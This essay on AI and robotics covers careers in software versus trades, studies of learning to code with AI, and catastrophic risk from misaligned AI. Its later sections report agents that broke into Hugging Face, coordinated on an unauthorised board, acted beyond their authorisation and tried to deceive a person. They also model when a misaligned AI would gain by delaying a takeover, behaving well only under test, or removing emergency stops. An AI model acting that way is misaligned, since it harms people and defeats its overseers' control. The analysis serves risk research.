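In the misaligned future, customers would probably pay $150 for a check, the same as in the easy-robotics future. If the AI behaves well whenever people check it, customers will estimate the same low chance of faults, so they might pay far less than the check is worth. Skill at finding hidden faults would be most useful in this future, but the market might not reward it.

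Knowledge of a field keeps its value best where few people have written it down. A programmer who has spent time in customers' kitchens may know things about leaks that no manual explains. That knowledge would be worth less in the easy-robotics future, because a company whose robots have repaired a million sinks would know more about leaks than any plumber or programmer.

### The dispute over learning to code

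Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI courses online, argues in *Learn the Language of Software* (2025) that discouraging people from programming will look like "some of the worst career advice ever given". Programming became easier when keyboards replaced punched cards, and more people took it up. Ng expects the same to happen now, including among marketers, scientists and recruiters. Ng couldn't get good pictures from an image generator, but a colleague who had studied art history and knew the words for styles and palettes could. Similarly, he thinks people who know some programming can direct an AI more precisely.

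Tim O'Reilly, whose company publishes programming books, argues that cheaper software has repeatedly created new uses for software, and he thinks employment falls only once people have all the software they want. If AI makes programmers ten times as productive and the opportunities for useful programming grow twentyfold, the world needs twice as many programmers. But if the opportunities grow less than tenfold, jobs disappear, as they do when the price elasticity of demand is below 1.

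The opposite forecast is also old. Ng quotes the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, who wrote in the 1960s that the programming occupation was more likely to become extinct than all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. Simon has been wrong for about 60 years, but for most of that time AI could write little code.

Ng and Simon could both be right, since Ng is mostly talking about a skill and Simon about an occupation. O'Reilly quotes the writer Chip Huyen, who points out that copying words onto paper counted as intellectual work when few people could read. As literacy spread, writing became more useful, but people could no longer earn a living just by being literate.

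The evidence from 2026 fits that combination fairly well. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest proportional gain in code contributions, which supports Ng's view that more kinds of people will program. O'Reilly's forecast has less support so far, because the extra apps haven't increased total use. The employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations fits the forecast of a shrinking occupation, but its cause is uncertain and it covers much more than programming.

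O'Reilly cites the economist James Bessen, who found that wages were flat or depressed for most of the first 50 years of the Industrial Revolution, partly because people took decades to learn to use the machines well. O'Reilly concludes that workers should start learning now. But if wages take as long to rise this time, a 20-year-old who follows that advice could retire before they do.

### Whether people learn to program when AI helps

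O'Reilly also cites Addy Osmani of Google, who describes a "70% problem" in which people who can't program get most of the way to a working product with AI, then get stuck because they can't debug the rest. If judging and repairing code is the skill that keeps its value, it matters whether people who learn with AI acquire it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised study for Anthropic. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

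The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The difference between the averages was 0.738 times the typical spread of scores (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.01), which means the average AI user scored below roughly three-quarters of the other group. With 26 people in each group, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

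The largest gap was in debugging. Developers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned to debug by having to fix them. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the average for the group without AI. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with.

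*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss when people worked on their own programs. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group built better games but understood their code much less well, with an effect size above 0.8. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, and only because they started with better code.

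Students with more background knowledge understood their code better in both groups. With the agent, however, novices submitted code as accurate as experts' code. An employer who judges applicants by a finished program could therefore miss which of them can repair it.

Other studies are less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten earlier studies with 1,069 programming students in total. On a scale very similar to Cohen's d, the average effect of AI on exam results was 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was 0.76 when students could use AI in the exam and −0.06 when they couldn't. The second figure better measures what they had learned, and it suggests neither a large gain nor a large loss.

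*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) even found that access to AI improved learning. The 211 undergraduates in the experiment had up to 35 minutes to study a topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an immediate test without AI, and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains faded for students who had AI write for them, but this group was very small.

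Incentives may explain part of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to work as fast as possible, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay. A junior programmer with a deadline is probably closer to Shen and Tamkin's participants. The two studies also covered different material. People can learn facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but debugging takes practice.

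The design of the AI tool matters too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary chatbot raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. Fan concludes that no study yet shows whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

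*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) has the longest record, following 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed more of these signs improved slightly less. Each standard deviation increase in the signs went with a rating gain that was smaller by about 6% of the average gain. The link was not significant among users who had qualified for contests that ban AI. This fits the idea that AI harms learning mainly when it replaces practice, but stronger programmers may just practise differently.

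### Fewer computer science students

American enrolment in computer and information science is already falling. In autumn 2026, it fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master's dips 3.7%* (2026) reports that enrolment grew by over 6% in both engineering and health degrees. The figures come from 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse, which will publish final figures in January.

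Rembert reports in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* that enrolment fell over two years by 18.4% among undergraduates and 27.1% among graduate students. AI may not be the only cause. Fewer foreign students have been coming to America, which could account for some of the graduate decline. Some students have also moved to related subjects. Data science and data analytics, which became separate categories in federal statistics only in 2020, had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse.

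Enrolment reflects what students expect, which can be wrong. They may be reacting to figures like the 7% unemployment rate among recent computer science graduates in 2024, but someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030. If the number of graduates falls by 12% and entry-level jobs fall by only 5%, each remaining graduate will have a better chance of finding a job. If those jobs fall by 30%, students who avoided the field will have made the right choice.

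### Is robotics a refuge for programmers?

Programmers might hope to be safer working on robots than on websites, and O'Reilly seems to partly agree. He says in passing that much of what programmers do may become obsolete for everyone except those who write software for embedded systems, the computers inside machines, but he doesn't explain the exception.

Being able to write code offers little protection from automation, since Claude programmed the robot dog in Project Fetch far faster than novices had. AI is less able to do work that requires someone on site, such as noticing that a valve sticks.

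Programmers would compete with technicians for that work. An AI can now write code for a technician who has maintained valves for ten years, but it can't give a programmer that experience. The work may therefore suit technicians who learn to direct an AI better than programmers who have never worked on machinery.

The number of jobs is also a problem. In the hard-robotics future, each robot needs a lot of engineering, but companies don't buy many robots. In the easy-robotics future, there are many robots, but a general-purpose robot by definition needs no new engineering for each task. Suppose a specialised robot takes 200 hours to program and a general-purpose one takes one hour to set up. Ten thousand specialised robots would require 2 million hours of work, or about 1,000 full-time jobs for a year, while a million general-purpose robots would require half as much. Demand for robotics programmers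 could be highest between these two futures, when companies are installing many robots that still need programming for each new task. People who already have the skills could do well for a decade, but relying on that demand for a 40-year career would be risky.

### An illustrative choice between software and a trade

Suppose a student must choose between careers in software and plumbing. The average annual earnings below are invented for illustration and allow for the cost of training.

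| Career | Robotics stays hard | Robotics becomes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbing | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Software | $55,000 | $40,000 |

Let p be the probability that robotics becomes easy. It includes the misaligned future, because wages there would look the same until the AI's behaviour changed, and what happened after that would probably affect both careers. Expected earnings, in thousands of dollars, are

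plumbing = 80 − 50p

software = 55 − 15p

The two are equal at p = 25/35, or about 71%. Below that, plumbing pays more on average, and above it software does.

The probability at which the choice flips depends heavily on the assumptions. If software paid $70,000 in the hard-robotics future, the choice would flip at 50%. If it paid only $30,000 in the easy-robotics future, plumbing would be at least as good at every probability. The second case is quite plausible, because an AI that solved robotics by writing software would probably also be better at replacing programmers.

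A cautious student might switch earlier, because plumbing has the worst outcome in the table. If equal percentage changes in income matter equally to the student, so that falling from $40,000 to $30,000 is as bad as falling from $80,000 to $60,000, the choice changes at about 57%.

When capable robots arrive matters as much as whether they do. Even if they are certain to arrive, the plumber earns $25,000 a year more until then and $10,000 a year less afterwards. Over a 40-year career, plumbing pays more in total if the robots take more than about 11 years to arrive.

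The student could also take an extra course for $20,000. One course has students memorize programming syntax, which adds nothing to earnings in either future. Another teaches fault-finding in heating controls, which adds $50,000 over a career if robotics stays hard and nothing if it becomes easy. The student can reject the syntax course without forecasting robotics. The fault-finding course pays off on average if p is below 60%. At p = 40%, its expected gain is $10,000 after subtracting the cost of the course.

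## Catastrophic risk if capable robots are run by misaligned AI

The estimates of wages and prices in the easy-robotics future assume that robots keep doing what their owners want. If misaligned AI runs the robots, they may stop doing so, and far more than people's incomes would be at stake. Whether an AI could turn against people and keep running without them depends partly on robots, because AI can't yet run a power station or replace its own chips.

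The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways an AI can acquire goals that nobody intended. Developers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without improving the answers. An AI may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Similarly, a plumbing AI rewarded whenever a customer reports a dry cupboard might learn either to repair leaks or to hide them until the customer has signed off.

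Faults like these fall far short of a catastrophe. According to Bengio and colleagues, people would lose control only if an AI were able to undermine human control, tended to do so, and were deployed in a way that gave it the chance. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

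### Why AI still needs people

One reason for calm is that an AI that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity. Spelled out, the dependence argument runs as follows:

1. AI needs power, chips and repairs.
2. People now supply them.
3. An AI that killed or disempowered people would lose that supply.
4. Capable robots could provide the supply instead.

The first three statements imply that an AI that wants to keep running has a reason to leave people alive and in charge. The fourth removes that reason, but the AI would still need a motive to act against people. The argument therefore concerns what restrains a misaligned AI and doesn't show that AI will be misaligned.

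AI needs upkeep. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to the way a living body constantly maintains itself. Electricity is a more urgent need than new chips. If 5% of chips failed each year, about half would still work after 13 years, but a data centre that loses its electricity supply stops when its backup generators run out of fuel. An AI could multiply for a while without new hardware by shrinking its models so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would need more chips, and therefore quartz mines, wafer factories, lithography machines and power stations.

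In the Asterisk debate, Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI going takes tens of millions of people, and Timothy Lee doesn't dispute it. Nobody has done a proper count. Automation won't reduce the number in proportion to the work that machines take over. Lee points out that if robots can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Suppose AI's supply chain has 50,000 sites, and each needs one person on hand at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about 4.2 full-time workers per site, or 210,000 people in total, even if each does only a few minutes of work a day.

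The third statement is the weakest because it treats killing people and ruling them as the same thing. AI systems that ruled people could order them to do physical work, such as repairing a transformer, which would be impossible if everyone were dead. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, credits her with the stronger claim that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency. In her own post, she says only that AI would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone.

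Also, dependence on people restrains an AI only if it plans ahead and aims to keep running. An AI that has only a short-term goal, or that overestimates how well its robots can maintain it without people, could cause a disaster that destroys it too.

As for the fourth statement, robots remove the restraint only if they are in the right places. A million laundry-folding robots in American homes would be of little use in a chip factory in Taiwan. AI might also have all the skills needed to run its supply chain but lack the opportunity, for example because power companies keep their human repair crews. Cotra expects such gaps to close quickly. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the industry by more than a couple of years.

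She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them. An AI might misjudge whether it still needs people as easily as its developers might.

### Cotra and Lee on when AI could manage alone

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee, a journalist who writes Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

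Lee bases his view largely on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's robots deliver lunches around a university. They looked ready to appear everywhere, and he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long the remaining cases would take. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years for the world to have 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

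He is particularly worried about repairs. A robot isn't worth having if a motor in its elbow wears out every week and it has to go back to the factory each time. Breakdowns would matter less if robots could repair one another. If a robot ran for 140 hours between repairs and each repair took another robot two hours, repairs would take only about 1.4% of the robots' working time. But somebody would still have to make and deliver the new motors, and repair is one of the things robots do worst.

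Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. Cotra replies that chips are in such demand that companies would already have trained AI to do those workers' jobs, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is less sure that companies would have a financial incentive to train AI for those jobs, because he supposes that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and mainly need people to fix the machines when something unusual happens.

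Cotra's forecast rests on the view that software limits robots more than hardware does. She expects physical skills to develop much as office skills did. Engineers first automated arithmetic and chess with separate programs, then trained models on such a broad range of text that coding, conversation and essay writing all arrived at around the same time. She also thinks AI might bypass robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some such route, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, yet nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

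The robotics evidence partly supports both forecasts. Better control software alone doubled Astra's success rate with the bottles, as Cotra would expect. Fingers that wear out quickly and repairs in cramped spaces fit Lee's view better. Giving the two forecasts equal weight puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years above 25%, so even a reader who takes Lee's doubts seriously has reason to prepare.

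Lee and Cotra are closer to agreeing on a weaker milestone that matters more for a takeover, AI running a whole society with human help. Lee agrees that this could in theory happen a decade or more before AI could do without people, if people wearing cameras and earpieces carried out its instructions. He hopes nobody would put up with that. Cotra thinks a few thousand people among millions of robots might be enough, while Lee has tens of millions of people in mind. The number matters because an AI could far more easily bribe, threaten or win over a thousand people than ten million.

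### Does hard robotics make misaligned AI safe?

Clumsy robots make it harder for AI to replace people, but an AI could harm people without robots by attacking the software behind power grids, banks or hospitals. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. An AI could also help someone make a biological weapon. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out, after testing, that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

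An AI that needs physical work done can pay or deceive people instead of using robots. According to Coefficient Giving, some people have come to believe that an AI was sentient and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes, and at least one family has reportedly blamed an AI company in court for a death. A courier can deliver a package without knowing who ordered it or why. But the most dangerous physical actions usually take several people, and any of them might refuse or call the police. If each of five people independently had a 70% chance of going along, the chance that all five would is only about 17%.

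The usual reply is that an AI that depends on human labour has reason to wait or cooperate. It would lose its own electricity if it brought down the power grid, and people would keep building data centres for it, and eventually robots, if it behaved well.

But waiting has risks for the AI too, since its developers may discover its goals or replace it with a model that has different ones. Suppose an attempt to seize control now would succeed with probability p, and an attempt in T years, with capable robots, would succeed with probability q. Each year, developers discover or replace the AI with probability d. Waiting then gives it a better chance if

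q × (1 − d)^T > p

With p = 10%, q = 60% and T = 10 years, the AI is more likely to succeed by waiting if d is below about 16%. Waiting gives it a 21% chance of success at d = 10%, but only 6% at d = 20%. These numbers are invented, and a real AI may not calculate like this, but the example shows that dependence is a less reliable restraint than it first appears. AI companies often replace their best models within months, so an AI would gain little by waiting unless it expected its successors to share its goals.

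Slower progress in robotics can make waiting less attractive to the AI. If d is 10% and capable robots are 20 years away instead of 10, waiting gives the AI about a 7% chance of success, compared with 10% if it acts now. An early attempt would probably fail and give people a warning, but even a failed attempt could do enormous damage.

An AI that decides to wait will behave well in the meantime, so good behaviour in the hard-robotics future is weak evidence that the AI wants what people want. That future mainly gives researchers more time to find out whether it does.

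### What robots add

At present, an AI mostly has to work through people to get things done in the physical world. With capable robots, it could use force directly. Coups are risky partly because soldiers can refuse to take part. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a robot safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, warn that in a heavily automated army, the number of people who have to agree to a coup could fall from thousands to a few. That danger exists even if every robot obeys orders, and misaligned robots would not need anyone's agreement. Coefficient Giving adds that robots could be catastrophic without forming an army, for example if they could run a biological laboratory by themselves.

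When one model runs many machines, their failures can also coincide. Suppose each of a million robots has a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 100 robots fail every day, and people get used to dealing with them. If the failures all come from one flaw in a shared model, no robots fail on most days, but about once every 27 years all million fail together. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases, but only the second could overwhelm every emergency service in a country.

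The kind of cloud control Isola describes would also remove much of the engineering effort that now limits how many machines one model can run.

Physical mistakes are also harder to undo than software mistakes. A company can reverse a bad update, but that doesn't repair a gas pipe that a robot has broken. Robots can also cause harm indirectly, for example by handing a knife to a toddler. Stopping a fleet can be slow because someone may have to visit warehouses, hospitals and private homes to shut the robots down. A permanent network connection would let the company stop every robot at once, but hackers or a misaligned AI could use the same connection to send commands to them all.

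### Off switches, slow factories and rival suppliers

Robots have weaknesses that software lacks. They can't copy themselves over the internet, and a person nearby can often stop one by removing its battery or shutting a door. Their batteries also run down, so many robots would stop within hours if people cut power to the chargers. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors works regardless of the AI's goals. Alt and colleagues worry that dexterous robots could remove it from their own bodies. Hiding or sealing the switch would make that harder, and in a workplace someone might notice a robot trying to remove it.

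Robot factories will also take years to build up, so people should see many small failures before robots are numerous enough to cause a large one. Alt and colleagues argue that robotics consists of many separate abilities, and that people can still choose what kinds of robots they want as those abilities arrive. This is reassuring if a misaligned AI is clumsy enough to reveal itself early, but much less so if it waits until robots are numerous before acting.

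A misaligned model could do less damage if robots from different suppliers ran on separately trained models. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of the robots and trained their own AI, one misaligned model would control only 10% of them, and the owners of the rest could use theirs to help stop it. That protection would largely disappear if all ten companies rented the same cloud model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told Luisa Rodriguez that he can imagine one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten "minds" would decide almost everything.

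### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board nobody had authorised. *AI risk moves from what agents can see* (ITWeb) reports that agents at Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. These included an attempt to deceive a person, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue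 AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

These incidents show that capable agents sometimes break rules to complete a task, and that their developers may not notice for a long time. They don't show that the agents wanted power or had any lasting goal of their own, and none of them involved robots. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the July attack a significant loss of control, while OpenAI calls it an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. Both descriptions could be right. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind such behaviour and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The British institute had switched off some safety filters, so the figure of 10 in 122 isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

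In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents couldn't yet operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. That judgement became outdated five months later, when a group of agents kept up the attack for days.

### Safety research on robots

Most work on robot safety concerns accidents. Existing standards are meant to keep machines from hitting people hard enough to injure them, and research on self-driving cars focuses on avoiding collisions. A plumbing robot has to touch nearly everything it works on. Alt and colleagues note that most jobs involving contact currently require a safety fence or similar equipment, which would be hard to fit around a kitchen sink.

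Safety methods developed for chatbots don't transfer neatly to robots. A chatbot can learn to refuse a dangerous request based on its wording, but the same instruction to a robot may be harmless in one room and dangerous in another. In Robocurve's experiment, the models went ahead with most of the deliberately dangerous tasks. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags led robots to bypass their safety rules. On IS-Bench, a safety test for robots, prompting a model to reason about safety made it safer but noticeably less capable.

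Hidden goals are even harder to test for. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. A simulated kitchen is easy to recognise, so an AI might behave well there but differently in a real one. Tests in real kitchens would be more convincing, but they are slow and expensive, and it would be unethical to stage the worst accidents with real children.

Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking argue in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* that very few techniques exist to interpret, align or control robot foundation models. They think researchers could adapt methods from older robotics and from language models. Häon and Stocking are launching an institute for this work, and Alt and colleagues are launching a laboratory, so both groups benefit if funders see the field as neglected. *Open questions in physical AI safety* similarly argues that companies are putting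 AI into cars, drones and warehouse robots too fast for safety work to keep up.

*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* compares policies in the US, Britain and the EU and concludes that rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars are insufficient for robots run by general AI. It recommends mandatory testing and certification, along with clearer liability when a robot causes harm. The EU's AI Act already treats most advanced robots as high-risk, but Alt and colleagues say engineers have no good technical way to provide the monitoring and oversight the law requires. Certification would probably catch a robot that grips too hard, but it would be much less likely to catch an AI that behaves well only during the test.

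### Losing influence while every robot obeys

People could also lose control without any AI disobeying. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns of a takeover by the people who control the most advanced AI. Disobedient AI, gradual loss of influence and a takeover by people differ in ways that matter for prevention.

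| Outcome | Does the AI obey its owners? | Who gains control? | Is there a decisive moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | No | The AI | Probably |
| Takeover by people who control AI | Yes | Those people | Probably |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, for the most part | Perhaps nobody in particular | No |

Solving misalignment would prevent the first outcome but could leave the other two just as likely. Both of those can happen in the easy-robotics future.

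Kulveit and colleagues' conference version, *Position*, distinguishes between the influence people have through explicit controls, such as votes and choices about what to buy, and the influence they have because institutions can't function without their participation. A city that relies on 5,000 plumbers has to listen when they strike, and it taxes their wages, so it has an interest in keeping them healthy and trained. Once robots mend the pipes, the city can ignore a strike and collect its taxes from robot owners. The plumbers lose this influence even though every robot does what its owner asks and nobody decided to take it away.

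*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the unintended result of many systems acting together, with no single agent or event as the cause. In its pathway, AI displaces workers until they can't afford basic necessities. An off switch would do little to prevent this, so much of the response would have to be changes in how society uses AI and supports people without work.

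Robots could make the process harder to reverse. Alt and colleagues compare it to how planners built cities around cars and now struggle to undo that design. If companies design warehouses, ports and eventually homes for machines, people may no longer fit into them easily. People would also forget how to do the work. A city that had relied on repair robots for 30 years would have few plumbers left to take over if it wanted to switch the robots off.

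Critics question how likely this slide is. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* points out that the only chart in Kulveit and colleagues' paper is modelled on a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh. In that scenario, useful tasks have a maximum complexity, so machines eventually do them all and workers' share of income collapses. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, complexity has no maximum and workers keep their share, at least initially. The chart therefore shows what happens if AI and robots can eventually do everything, but the dispute is over whether they can.

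Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that drifts towards disaster without serious opposition. Their scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and he thinks protest, political movements and refusal to use AI would change society's course. He also expects that the biggest upheaval may come before the technology does, because people will act on what they believe is coming, just as a bank can fail because customers who fear its collapse all withdraw their money.

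Jedlička is right that people react, as the opposition to self-driving cars already shows. But some kinds of resistance, such as strikes, work because employers need people's labour, and robots would remove that need. Votes are more durable. Retired people do little paid work and still have a lot of influence in most democracies, although those countries depend on the labour of younger people. No large democracy has operated without needing most of its citizens' work. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes come closest, and many of them are undemocratic, though probably for several reasons.

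Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need people. If robotics proves hard, that period would last longer for plumbers, nurses and builders, who could still strike. Office workers who had already lost their jobs to AI couldn't strike unless they moved into physical work. Alt and colleagues fear that some people would end up in insecure jobs, doing whatever the machines can't yet do at a pace the machines set.
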